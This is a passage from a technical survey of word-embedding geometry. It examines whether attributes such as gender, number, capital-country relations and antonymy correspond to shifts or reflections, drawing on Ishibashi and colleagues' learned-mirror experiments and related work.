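If *king* and *woman* together predict the same neighbours as *queen* and *man* together, the term containing $P(c \mid a,b)$ is the same for both sets. The vectors for *king* and *woman* then have the same sum as those for *queen* and *man*, so the difference between *king* and *queen* equals the difference between *man* and *woman*. Both equalities are subject to errors that depend on how far the words in each set are from being independent. This account has the advantage of explaining where the error comes from,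 but Ethayarajh and colleagues object that it was presented without systematic evidence that the relationship holds in practice.

### Why a few hundred dimensions can be enough

A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a PMI table with 100 million entries, which 200-dimensional vectors can't reproduce exactly. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of 200-dimensional vectors made from Wikipedia. Vectors fitted to the PMI table by least squares solved 8.4% of a standard set of analogy problems, while word2vec vectors solved 68.0%. So PMI factorisation describes what word2vec would do with unlimited dimensions, but it is a poor guide to the vectors people use.

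The trouble comes from words that rarely or never occur together. Their PMI runs off towards minus infinity, and these huge negative values dominate the fit. Karkada and colleagues replaced PMI with

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} = 2\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{PMI}(i,j)}{2}\right),$$

which is close to PMI when PMI is small but never falls below −2. Fitting this table solved 66.3% of the problems, nearly as many as word2vec. They also proved that, for a slightly simplified version of word2vec, the best possible vectors are built from the leading eigenvectors of this table, one for each dimension. A further derivation, which they have not yet made fully rigorous, indicates that training from small random vectors learns these eigenvectors one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue. An attribute therefore gets into the vectors only if it affects enough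 of the table to show up in the leading eigenvectors.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why attributes like gender might do so. In their model a word is nothing but a list of binary attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. If the two values of attribute $k$ are equally common, it multiplies the chance rate of co-occurrence by $1 + s_k$ when two words agree on it and by $1 - s_k$ when they differ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

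$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k},$$

where $\alpha_i^k$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$. Apart from the constant, this is an inner product. Giving word $i$ the coordinates $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha_i^k$ reproduces it exactly, with one dimension for each attribute however many words there are.

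For example, let gender have strength 0.5 and royalty 0.8. *King* is then at (0.74, 1.05), *queen* at (−0.74, 1.05), *man* at (0.74, −1.05) and *woman* at (−0.74, −1.05). Both gender differences are (1.48, 0), so adding or subtracting this vector maps each word exactly to its counterpart. Both midpoints lie on the vertical line through zero, so reflecting across that line is also exact. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the vectors are still an affine function of the attributes, so the shifts remain exact.

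Real vocabularies are less regular, but the result holds up well when data are noisy or missing. Korchinski and colleagues took a model with 12 attributes, added noise and deleted 85% of the words, which removes more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, and analogies still worked well. They also deleted every co-occurrence between counterparts, such as *king* with *queen*. With $d$ attributes, that affects only $2^d$ of the table's $4^d$ entries, and accuracy barely changed, either in the model or in Wikipedia data. The gender direction comes from how gender affects which words a word appears with in general, and hardly at all from *king* and *queen* appearing together.

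The model has no invariant words like *person*, though, because every word in it has one of two values for every attribute. It therefore gives a reason for pairs to be symmetric about a mirror, but not for invariant words to lie on it. Korchinski and colleagues also note that the model leaves out words with several meanings and attributes arranged in hierarchies.

Properties with more than two values can produce different shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, and proved that this places the months on a closed loop. On a circle, the step from June to July is opposite to the step from December to January, so no single shift can move every month forward by one, though a rotation can.

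### How parallel are real pairs?

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* contains the best-known measurement. It used ten word pairs, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. It scaled each pair's difference vector to length 1 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' squared length, then the best direction at right angles to that one, and so on. The first direction accounted for most of the squared length. Ten random vectors in 300 dimensions would be nearly at right angles to one another, so each component would account for roughly a tenth. A simulation with 1,000 random draws showed only a gentle decline from one component to the next.

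This analysis uses a matrix proportional to $\sum dd^\top$, the part of $S$ that contains the differences. It leaves out the part that contains the midpoints, which a reflection also depends on.

The same paper states that the differences are not parallel in practice because of associations specific to each pair, second meanings such as the verb *to grandfather*, and chance variation in the counts. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (Dev, 2020) compared male-female pairs with random word pairs and random vectors, and also found roughly one important gender direction.

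In a 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues took about 30 difference vectors for each of several relations, such as that between *went* and *going*, and examined the eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, which followed the distribution that random matrix theory predicts for noise. The average difference vector accounted for more than 90% of that eigenvalue in every relation. Within a relation, a difference vector thus looks like a shared vector plus noise that varies from pair to pair.

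How large is the shared part? Ishibashi measured the cosine between each difference vector and the average difference. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the component of the difference along the average has length $\|d\|\cos\theta$, so it holds a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the squared length. Ishibashi reports the mean and variance of the cosines, and the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. For gender in word2vec,

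$$\overline{\cos^2\theta} = 0.39^2 + 0.05 = 0.152 + 0.05 \approx 0.20.$$

| Attribute | word2vec: mean cosine | Variance | Share along the average | GloVe: share along the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.05 | 20% | 17% |
| Singular and plural | 0.18 | 0.01 | 4% | 6% |
| Capital and country | 0.61 | 0.02 | 39% | 39% |

These shares are far above chance, so the shared direction is real, even for grammatical number. A random direction in 300 dimensions would account for 0.3% on average. Each pair also contributes to the average it is compared with, which inflates its share slightly. With 53 gender pairs, as in Ishibashi's training data, even unrelated differences would have a share of about 2%.

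The average direction is also a minor part of most differences between paired words. A mirror removes only the component of a difference along its normal. If the normal is the average direction, every midpoint lies on the mirror, and all differences are equally long, the remaining error for gender is 80% of the squared distance between counterparts. A typical reflected vector is then 89% of the original distance from its target, compared with 98% for number and 78% for capitals. A shift by the average does a little worse because it moves every word by the same amount. For gender, it removes only 15% of the squared distance, which is the square of the mean cosine.

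A different single normal could do only somewhat better on the same pairs, because the average is already close to the dominant direction.

### Why analogy scores look better than the geometry

Word2vec solves 68% of analogy problems even though so little of the difference is shared, in large part because a rule excludes the input words from the possible answers. Karkada and colleagues apply this rule, as is usual, in the formula behind their scores. Without it, the top answer is usually the starting word, which is why accuracy fell from 74% to 21% in the comparison by Nissim and colleagues.

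Geometry explains why the rule makes such a difference. Let $b$ be the shift and $d$ the difference between a word and its counterpart. The edited vector is $\|b\|$ away from its starting word and $\|d - b\|$ away from the counterpart. The counterpart is nearer only if

$$\|d - b\|^2 < \|b\|^2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b\cdot d > \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

Since $b \cdot d$ is at most $\|b\|\,\|d\|$, this cannot happen when the distance to the counterpart is more than twice the length of the shift. Averaging shortens the shift, because the parts of the differences that the pairs don't share cancel out.

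Ishibashi's figures fit this well. In word2vec, the average shift has length 1.17 for gender, 0.75 for number and 1.82 for capitals, so it can reach counterparts up to twice that far away (2.34, 1.50 and 3.64). These limits are approximate because the lookup uses cosines instead of distances. The pairs that Ishibashi picked as the best single shifts are 2.91, 3.07 and 2.76 apart, so only the capital pair is within reach. When the starting word was allowed as an answer and the right sign was supplied for every word, the average shift found the counterpart for 14.6% of gender words, 0.5% of singular and plural words, and 36% of capitals and countries.

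The difference vector of the best single pair did much better, at 37.5%, 6.3% and 64%, even though it is less aligned with the other pairs. Its mean cosine with them is 0.28 for gender, compared with 0.39 for the average difference vector. A short shift often leaves the result closest to the starting word, so a longer shift can do better even if its direction is slightly worse.

Excluding the starting word removes this hurdle. The nearest remaining word is often the plural, as *apples* was for *apple*, so plurals can look easy in analogy tests. Yet the component shared by the singular-to-plural difference vectors accounts for only about 4% of their squared length.

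Reflection must also bring a word's vector closer to its counterpart than to its starting point. Suppose a pair's midpoint lies on the mirror, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the pair's difference $d$ and the mirror's normal. The reflected vector is then $\|d\|\cos\theta$ from its starting word and $\|d\|\sin\theta$ from the counterpart. It is nearer the counterpart only if $\theta$ is below 45°, which means that the cosine is above 0.71 and more than half of the squared length of $d$ lies along the normal. The mean cosines in the table are all below 0.71, although individual pairs vary enough that some exceed it.

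In high-dimensional embeddings, a shift can return the right word without landing close to it. As Karkada and colleagues added dimensions, the shared signal grew at first and then weakened relative to the noise, so the edited vectors landed further from their targets. But accuracy often stayed high because the words had also spread out. *Japan* + *Paris* − *France* landed further from *Tokyo* than before, but fewer other words were near *Tokyo*. A nearest-word score therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether differences are parallel, with or without the starting word among the candidates.

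### How much the choice of pairs matters

If each difference is a shared vector plus noise, a direction estimated from few pairs will contain a lot of noise. The size of the effect follows from the mean cosines. Let $f$ be the square of the mean cosine, and take two separate lists of $n$ pairs for the same attribute. If the noise is unrelated from pair to pair, the average differences of the two lists should have a cosine of about

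$$\frac{nf}{nf + 1 - f}.$$

With Ishibashi's word2vec figures this gives:

| Attribute | 1 pair in each list | 10 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Singular and plural | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Capital and country | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Two researchers who each chose ten gender pairs at random from such a list would get directions about 50° apart. They would need hundreds of singular-plural pairs to get number directions that agree closely.

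Carefully chosen pairs are more likely to share one direction. If the differences between the words in each of the ten pairs in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* were all equally similar, they would need a cosine of at least 0.44 with each other for one component to account for most of the variance. The corresponding value for Ishibashi's gender pairs is about 0.15, although both studies used Google's 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. The ten pairs are mostly pronouns, family words and other very common words, whereas Ishibashi's list also includes *stallion* and *mare*, *rooster* and *hen*, and *stepbrother* and *stepsister*. A direction that looks dominant among pronouns and close relatives may therefore be much weaker among the other words an edit has to handle.

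The same paper compared the ten pairs one at a time. Crowdworkers suggested words that are male or female by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that carry a stereotype, such as *sewing*. The researchers kept the 50 most frequent male and 50 most frequent female suggestions of each kind, then used each pair to classify them. For example, the pair *she* and *he* classifies a word as female if its vector is closer to *she*.

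| Pair | Correct on words gendered by definition | Correct on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| *daughter*, *son* | 93% | 91% |
| *herself*, *himself* | 93% | 89% |
| *she*, *he* | 92% | 89% |
| *woman*, *man* | 90% | 83% |
| *female*, *male* | 84% | 75% |
| *Mary*, *John* | 75% | 87% |

The best word pair for one purpose isn't always the best for another. *Mary* and *John* did worst of the ten pairs on words gendered by definition but beat *woman* and *man* on stereotypes.

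These classifiers also test hyperplanes directly. The points equally far from *she* and *he* form the mirror that exchanges those two words, and the classifier checks which side of it a word is on. A mirror taken from a single pair puts most gendered words on the correct side, while guessing would be right half the time. This is much easier than exchanging words with their counterparts, since a word can be on the correct side even if only a small part of its difference from its counterpart lies along the mirror's normal.

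## How well does a learned mirror exchange word pairs?

Yoichi Ishibashi, Katsuhito Sudoh, Koichiro Yoshino and Satoshi Nakamura fitted mirrors to lists of word pairs and counted how many new words were reflected onto their counterparts. In word2vec, a single mirror worked for about a fifth of gender words and around two-fifths of capitals and countries, but for hardly any plurals or antonyms. Giving each word its own mirror worked much better, but this isn't evidence that one hyperplane can capture an attribute, because the method no longer assumes a single hyperplane.

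### Data and fitting

Ishibashi and colleagues' 2019 report covered only gender in word2vec. In 2020 they added number, capitals and antonyms, and ran every test in GloVe as well. A journal version appeared in 2021, and Ishibashi's 2023 thesis used longer lists for every attribute except capitals.

| Attribute | Training words, 2020 | Test words, 2020 | Training words, thesis | Test words, thesis |
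|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58 | 24 | 106 | 48 |
| Singular and plural | 180 | 50 | 3,624 | 776 |
| Capital and country | 118 | 50 | 118 | 50 |
| Antonyms | 2,708 | 580 | 5,002 | 642 |

Each 2020 pair counts as two words in the table, because the map has to work in both directions. The gender test had 12 pairs, so each of its 24 words is worth 4.2 percentage points. The single mirror mapped 5 of the 24 words correctly in word2vec. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval would be 9% to 40%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a mirror that brings *king* close to *queen* brings *queen* equally close to *king*.

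The network that outputs the single mirror's normal $a$ and point $c$ has only one input, a vector that identifies the attribute. For a single attribute this input is the same for every word, so the network is just a roundabout way of choosing $a$ and $c$. Written out, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{(x,t)\in\mathcal{A}} \|f(v_x) - v_t\|^2 + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{N}} \|f(v_x) - v_x\|^2,$$

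where $f$ is the reflection, $\mathcal{A}$ contains the training words with their counterparts and $\mathcal{N}$ contains the invariant training words. Because each term is an average, four invariant words have the same total weight as 29 gender pairs. In his thesis, Ishibashi pooled both kinds of word into one average, so there the balance depends on how many invariant words the training data contain.

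The 2020 experiments used between 4 and 50 invariant words for training and 1,000 for testing. According to Ishibashi and colleagues' Japanese conference paper from March 2020, the test words were a random sample of the embedding's vocabulary, excluding words used elsewhere. Google's word2vec vocabulary has three million entries, many of them names and phrases. The thesis used a sample from WordNet, a dictionary database, which is closer to ordinary English. Neither sample concentrates on words with a gender association, such as *flight attendant*. A gender mirror is most likely to move these invariant words, so a high stability score is only weak evidence that it leaves them in place.

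### One mirror for a whole attribute

The single mirror's accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Attribute | word2vec, 2020 | word2vec, thesis | GloVe, 2020 | GloVe, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 20.8 | 22.9 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Singular and plural | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Capital and country | 36.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| Antonyms | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Stability was at least 99.8% in every one of these tests.

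In word2vec, the shared part of the difference vectors was 39% for capitals, 20% for gender and 4% for number, which predicts this order. These shares resemble the accuracies partly by coincidence, because a share is an average over pairs, whereas accuracy depends on how many words pass a threshold. For a mirror through a pair's midpoint, that threshold is a cosine of 0.71 between the pair's difference vector and the mirror's normal.

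If the normal is the average difference, we estimate that about 8% of gender pairs, 25% of capital-country pairs and practically no singular-plural pairs would clear that threshold in word2vec. This assumes that the cosines follow a bell curve with the mean and variance that Ishibashi measured. The learned mirrors did better on gender and capitals, perhaps because training found a better normal or because the real cosines don't follow a bell curve. For GloVe, the estimates are 3%, 25% and practically none, while the mirrors in the thesis scored 10.4%, 24% and 0.5%.

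The mirror fails on plurals even with plenty of training pairs. The thesis used 1,812 singular-plural pairs, about 20 times as many as the 2020 paper and far more than the space has dimensions, but the mirror exchanged only 4 of the 776 test words in word2vec. If one hyperplane could exchange singulars with plurals in these embeddings, that many pairs should have been enough to find it.

For the other two kinds of pair, the mirror at least beats the most obvious alternative, the average shift. In the thesis, the mirror scored 22.9% and 44% in word2vec, while the shift scored 14.6% and 36% even though it was given the correct sign for each word. The gap was wider in GloVe, where the mirror scored 10.4% and 24% and the shift scored 0% and 6%.

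### Why almost any mirror is stable

In every single-mirror failure that Ishibashi examined in word2vec, for all four attributes, the word nearest to the result was the input word. In the 2020 paper, for example, applying the gender edit to "the woman got married when you were a boy" with the single mirror left the sentence unchanged. On antonyms, the mirror scored 0% accuracy and 100% stability, the same as a map that does nothing.

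Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that invariant words stay put because they lie on or near the mirror. In a space with 300 dimensions, most words are close to almost any mirror through the middle of the embedding, so a stability of nearly 100% may be less impressive than it seems. The 2019 report extends the explanation to two attributes. A word that neither mirror moves must lie where the two mirrors cross, which still leaves a 298-dimensional space.

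To see why, take a word vector $v$ of length 1 and a mirror through the origin with unit normal $u$. The cosine between the vector and its mirror image is

$$v \cdot \text{Ref}(v) = 1 - 2(u\cdot v)^2.$$

If $u$ points in a random direction, the average value of $(u \cdot v)^2$ is 1/300, because the 300 squared coordinates of $v$ add up to 1. The average cosine between $v$ and its reflection is therefore 0.993, a turn of less than 7°. The lookup returns another word only if the reflection turns $v$ by more than half the angle to that word. If the nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.7 with $v$, it is 46° away, so the turn must exceed 23°. For that, $u \cdot v$ must be about 3.4 times its typical size, which happens for fewer than one random direction in a thousand.

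A mirror picked at random could thus have a stability of about 99.9%. Learned normals aren't random and real word vectors don't spread evenly in all directions, so this is only a rough guide, but the experiments fit it well. In GloVe, the single mirror had a stability of 100% for all four attributes even when the training data contained no invariant words. In the 2019 report, the gender mirror had a stability of 97.1% when trained without invariant words and 95.6% when trained with 50.

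Every reflection moves some points in the space, but training can find one that barely moves the words by choosing a normal along which they hardly vary. When no reflection brings words closer to their counterparts, the least-squares reflection is the one that increases the total squared distance between them the least.

Ishibashi tested whether the words that failed to move were unusually close to their counterparts, and found no difference in distance between pairs that changed and pairs that didn't. This is expected for a single mirror that passes through the pairs' midpoints, because the 0.71 threshold depends only on the angle between the pair's difference vector and the mirror's normal, not on that vector's length.

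### A mirror for each word

Ishibashi and colleagues' remedy for pairs that don't fit a single mirror is to compute a new one from each input. The procedure has five steps:

1. Look up the word's vector $v_x$.
2. Join it to the vector that identifies the attribute.
3. Feed the result to two small networks, one of which outputs a normal $a$ and the other a point $c$.
4. Reflect $v_x$ across the hyperplane that $a$ and $c$ define.
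5. Return the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result.

The networks compute a mirror from each word's vector rather than choosing one from a fixed set. Similar vectors produce similar mirrors, so if training has produced a mirror that sends *hero* to *heroine*, a word close to *hero* will get almost the same one. Ishibashi also tried a version in which the two networks share most of their weights, which made little difference.

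The gains were large. These are accuracies and stabilities in per cent:

| Attribute | word2vec, 2020 | GloVe, 2020 | word2vec, thesis | GloVe, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 41.7 / 99.9 | 45.8 / 99.7 | 41.7 / 98.5 | 37.5 / 99.2 |
| Singular and plural | 22.0 / 99.4 | 50.0 / 99.1 | 44.2 / 95.9 | 45.0 / 99.3 |
| Capital and country | 58.0 / 99.4 | 76.0 / 99.2 | 62.0 / 100 | 74.0 / 100 |
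| Antonyms | 28.8 / 100 | 33.5 / 100 | 11.2 / 75.2 | 12.3 / 93.3 |

The gender gain in 2020 comes from only five extra words out of 24, but the plural gain in the thesis is clear, at 343 of 776 words in word2vec compared with 4 for the single mirror. Ishibashi also trained the word2vec models ten times with different random starting values. Accuracy on validation words had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points for gender, 4.2 for capitals, and below 2 for the other two attributes.

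GloVe did better than word2vec on capitals, and Ishibashi suggests that this kind of editing works better in embeddings that solve analogies well. The evidence is thin, since GloVe scored only slightly higher on analogies (75.1%, against 74.0% for word2vec). The single mirror also did worse in GloVe than in word2vec on capitals and gender, the opposite of what one would expect if GloVe simply had the more regular geometry.

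We can learn very little about hyperplanes from these gains, because any two different points have a mirror that exchanges them, namely the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them.

Now take any function $g$ on the space, however strange. For each $v$ that $g$ moves, choose the mirror with $a = g(v) - v$ and $c = (v + g(v))/2$. Where $g(v) = v$, any mirror through $v$ will do. The word-dependent reflection then equals $g$ everywhere. It can send *king* to *queen*, or to *cabbage*, and neither result would show that male and female words lie on opposite sides of anything. (Real networks are of limited size and can only approximate such functions, but that is true of any network.)

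The accuracy on new words still shows that a smooth function can often predict a word's counterpart from the word's own vector, without a label marking *king* as male. This is a weaker kind of regularity than one mirror for a whole attribute, and the number of adjustable parameters gives a sense of how much weaker. If each network has one hidden layer of 300 units, as the 2020 description suggests, the two networks have about 540,000 parameters in total, compared with 300 for a single mirror.

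The thesis plots the normals that the networks produced. The normals of paired words are close together, and each attribute forms a cluster. Some clustering is expected in both versions, because one used separate networks for the four attributes and the other included the attribute's vector in the input. A better test would be whether all the mirrors for one attribute coincide. If they did, the single mirror would score as well as the word-dependent one.

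Ishibashi and colleagues also measured how far words lie from their mirrors, and found invariant words close to them and attribute words further away. They use this to explain the high stability. But each word has a different mirror here, and a word's distance from its mirror is half the distance that the reflection moves it. So the measurement only confirms that invariant words move less than attribute words, which the scores had already shown, and doesn't show that invariant words share a hyperplane.

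With this freedom, a second edit is no longer guaranteed to undo the first. In the 2019 report, applying the gender edit twice to a sample sentence about someone's father restored every word, but one sentence is too little evidence to tell how often this works. A word can reach its counterpart and return only if both edits are correct, so an accuracy of 41.7% means that at most 41.7% of the test words can do so.

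There are other ways to make a mirror more flexible. *FairFlow* (2024), which generates word pairs for rewriting text, trains an invertible network to re-express a word's embedding in new coordinates, with an attribute such as gender confined to the first $k$ of them. Swapping the values of those coordinates and running the network backwards produces a counterpart, and a majority vote selects the most frequent result for each word. If $T$ is any invertible map and $S$ is a step that undoes itself, then

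$$(T^{-1}ST)(T^{-1}ST) = T^{-1}SST = I,$$

so the whole edit undoes itself as well. With a step $S$ that reverses one coordinate, this amounts to a curved mirror that is the same for every word. A model of this kind could test whether an attribute has one boundary without requiring it to be flat.

### A head start for small changes

Ishibashi and colleagues also tested an ordinary network that takes in a word's vector and outputs the edited one, a natural alternative if a word-dependent mirror can imitate any function. In 2020 the network found the counterpart of 8.3% of gender words, 4% of singulars and plurals and 12% of capitals and countries in word2vec. It also changed nearly every other word, with a stability of at most 2.7%. Its version of the sentence about the woman and the boy contained *girlfriend*, *fiancee* and the name of a newspaper.

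The difference is probably due to how the two methods behave before training. The mirror network initially outputs a normal that has little to do with the word, so the reflection moves the word only slightly, as a random mirror would. The plain network initially sends words to arbitrary places and has to learn to reproduce 300 coordinates for every word it should leave alone. It can't learn to do this for the rest of the vocabulary from 58 gender words and a few invariant ones.

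This head start isn't always enough. In the 2019 report, the word-dependent mirror's stability for gender was 35.8% with no invariant words in the training data and 96.9% with four. In the 2020 results for GloVe, adding four invariant words raised the stability for number from 53.3% to 99.1%, but stability for gender, capitals and antonyms was already above 99% without them. The plain network still changed more than 90% of invariant words after training on 50 of them.

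The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of reflecting from the effect of starting close to the original vector. A network that outputs a small displacement and adds it to the word's vector would also start close to the original, but without reflecting, so it would be a more informative baseline than the plain network. Another useful control would be to pair the training words at random and measure how much of the stability remains.

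Even in the thesis, when the word-dependent mirror fails on gender, it usually changes the word's vector too little. The result was still the input word in 86% of the gender failures that Ishibashi analysed in word2vec, compared with 64% of the failures for number, 42% for antonyms and 37.5% for capitals.

### Where other methods did as well or better

Some of the comparisons favour the alternatives. The table gives accuracies in word2vec, with the 2020 figure before the thesis figure.

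| Method | Gender | Singular and plural | Capital and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-dependent mirror | 41.7 / 41.7 | 22.0 / 44.2 | 58.0 / 62.0 |
| Best single difference, always added | 25.0 / 22.9 | 2.0 / 3.2 | 32.0 / 32.0 |
| Best single difference, correct sign supplied | 62.5 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 6.3 | 64.0 / 64.0 |
| Plain network | 8.3 / 10.4 | 4.0 / 40.1 | 12.0 / 18.0 |

In the 2020 study, a shift with the correct sign did much better on gender than any mirror, getting 15 of 24 words right (62.5%) against 10. The researchers had tried the difference vector of every training pair and kept the one that worked best on validation words, so this shift was especially good. In the 2019 report, a difference vector from a typical training pair was right only 15.9% of the time. In the thesis, which had twice as many test words, the best difference vector got 37.5%, slightly below the word-dependent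 mirror, so the 62.5% may be partly due to the small test set. On capitals in word2vec, the shift beat the mirror in both studies, by three words out of 50 in 2020 and by one in the thesis. In GloVe, the mirror did better in both, with 76% and 74% against 44% and 48% for the shift.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the shift relies on someone knowing that *king* is male. Adding the same difference to every word removes that advantage and gives an accuracy close to the single mirror's. But in 2020 this version of the gender shift changed 28% of the invariant words in word2vec, which should stay the same, whereas the single mirror changed 0.2%.

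The plain network improved greatly with more data. For singular and plural, the thesis reports 40.1% accuracy and 95.1% stability in word2vec, against 44.2% and 95.9% for the word-dependent mirror. Ishibashi also trained one plain network on all four attributes, using 8,850 words with an attribute, plus invariant ones. Its stability then exceeded 95% for every attribute in both embeddings. In GloVe, this network got 27.1% of gender words right, more than twice as many as the jointly trained word-dependent mirror (12.5%). The mirror was still more accurate on capitals, with 36% against 26%.

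The word-dependent mirror thus helps most when training pairs are scarce, as they are when gender and capitals are trained separately. In those cases, the plain network's stability in the thesis remained low, at 5.7% and 9.2% in word2vec. This fits the idea that reflection gives the model a head start better than the idea that it captures the shape of the attribute. If it did capture that shape, its lead should persist when the plain network has enough examples.

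The same pattern holds for antonyms. In the thesis, the plain network beat the word-dependent mirror on both scores in word2vec, with 12.5% accuracy and 92.4% stability against 11.2% and 75.2%. The mirror's accuracy also fell as its stability rose. Without invariant words in training, it was 12.5% accurate but changed about three-quarters of the invariant test words. With the largest share of invariant words in training, the two versions of the mirror were 75.2% and 96.2% stable, and the more stable one was only 7.2% accurate.

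Antonym accuracy in word2vec had been 28.8% in 2020, on a list of noun antonyms. The thesis used a larger list drawn from WordNet and Wordnik, an online dictionary, and its test words included verbs and adjectives. Stricter scoring can't explain the lower accuracy in the thesis, which accepted any of a word's listed opposites, while the 2020 paper accepted only one. The two figures aren't comparable without a test of both methods on the same list, and 28.8% shouldn't be taken as the method's general accuracy on opposites.

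### Right answers in second or third place

TransE, the shift model from research on knowledge graphs, has the strangest scores in the thesis. On gender, it never ranked the counterpart first but often ranked it in the top three. The pattern was much the same for number (76.3% in the top three in word2vec) and capitals (80%). Only antonyms scored much lower, at 20.2%.

The proof that a shift can exchange two words only if it is zero doesn't quite apply here. Ishibashi gave the model two learned matrices, $P$ for the input word and $Q$ for the answer, so that an exchange with shift $\ell$ requires

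$$Px + \ell = Qt, \qquad Pt + \ell = Qx.$$

These equations have solutions with $x \neq t$. For example, if $Q = I$, $P = I - 2uu^\top$ and $\ell = 2(u\cdot c)u$, then $Px + \ell$ is the reflection of $x$ across the hyperplane through $c$ with unit normal $u$. Ishibashi's TransE could have learned a single mirror, except that its matrices reduced the vectors to 200 dimensions.

TransE's training method probably explains why it didn't get that far. It compares a true pair with a false one, made by replacing one of the two words with a random word, and adjusts the parameters until the true pair is closer by some margin. *King* and *queen* are much closer to each other than to a random word, so if $P$ and $Q$ are nearly equal and $\ell$ is nearly zero, *queen* is a closer match than almost all the false answers used in training. *King* is closer still, but it is rarely chosen as the random replacement,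 so training seldom corrects the error. The lookup then ranks *king* first and *queen* shortly after it. This would also explain why TransE had a stability of 100% for every attribute.

Knowledge graphs built from WordNet show a similar pattern. In *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (2016), TransE ranked the right answer first 8.9% of the time and among the top three 82.3% of the time. *Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports 11.3% and 88.8% for TransE on the same data. Relations that hold in both directions were especially hard. For "similar to", the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer was 0.244, while ranking it second every time would have given 0.5. For the one-way relation between a word and a more general one, such as *dog* and *animal*, the average was 0.446.

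The 2016 paper proposes ComplEx, a model that replaces shifts with products of complex numbers and can represent two-way relations exactly. It scored a perfect 1.000 on "similar to". Ishibashi also tried ComplEx on word pairs but left out the results because its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison. A model evidently needs more than a way to represent an exchange. In a knowledge graph, ComplEx can learn a word's vector from other facts about that word, whereas attribute transfer tests the model on words missing from the training pairs.

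An ordinary shift also tends to rank the correct answer second. In the 2019 report, shifting by the average gender difference, with the correct sign supplied, ranked the counterpart first for only 3 of the 24 test words, but in the top two for 15 and the top three for 16. The corresponding counts were 6, 10 and 13 for the single mirror, and 11, 14 and 15 for the word-dependent mirror. The average shift therefore beat the word-dependent mirror by one word on the top-three measure, despite ranking the counterpart first for 3 words rather than 11.

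## Can opposites be exchanged by flipping one coordinate?

Opposites such as *hot* and *cold* seem well suited to reflection because they share nearly all their meaning and differ in one respect. Researchers have found a direction that separates favourable words from unfavourable ones fairly well, and reversing a word's component along that direction is a reflection. But many opposites differ in something other than favourability, and the published tests of this method don't measure how often the reversal produces the correct opposite.

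### Why opposites have similar vectors

*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that embeddings place opposites close together because they fit the same contexts, as in "the water is hot" and "the water is cold." In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) compared the cosine similarities within antonym pairs and within synonym pairs, and the two sets of values looked much alike in several embeddings.

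In the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, an attribute that changes the chance of co-occurrence by 50% gets coordinates of ±0.74, as gender did in the earlier example. One that changes it by only 10% gets ±0.32, so it contributes less than a fifth as much to the squared distance between words.

Reflection can still work when opposites are close together, because the 45° threshold doesn't depend on distance. But when the part of their difference that other pairs share is small, accidental differences between the two words' contexts easily outweigh it. There are also more wrong answers nearby, because *burning* and *scorching* may be as close to *hot* as *cold* is.

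### Reversing the whole vector

Yih, Zweig and Platt (2012), in *Polarity Inducing Latent Semantic Analysis*, avoided the problem by building vectors from a thesaurus. They made a table with a row for each thesaurus entry and a column for each word, and then compressed the columns to 300 numbers each with a standard method that roughly preserves cosines. The entry for *acrimony* lists *rancor* as a synonym and *goodwill* and *affection* as antonyms. If the table simply marks each listed word with a 1, all four words get the same column. Yih and colleagues gave antonyms a minus sign instead:

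| Entry | acrimony | rancor | goodwill | affection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *acrimony* | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| *affection* | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Synonyms now have a cosine of 1 and antonyms a cosine of −1, so negating a word's vector, $v \mapsto -v$, gives its opposite. Flipping the sign of every coordinate works here because the table records little besides synonymy and antonymy.

Yih and colleagues tested the vectors on 950 questions from the GRE, an American admissions exam. Each question asks which of five words is most nearly opposite to a given word. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of attempted questions answered correctly with the share of all questions answered correctly. Looking up antonyms in the thesaurus scored 0.59, and the signed table scored 0.60 before compression and 0.77 after. Compression evidently recovers oppositions that the thesaurus doesn't list.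 Further training and a method for words missing from the thesaurus raised the score to 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the best earlier system.

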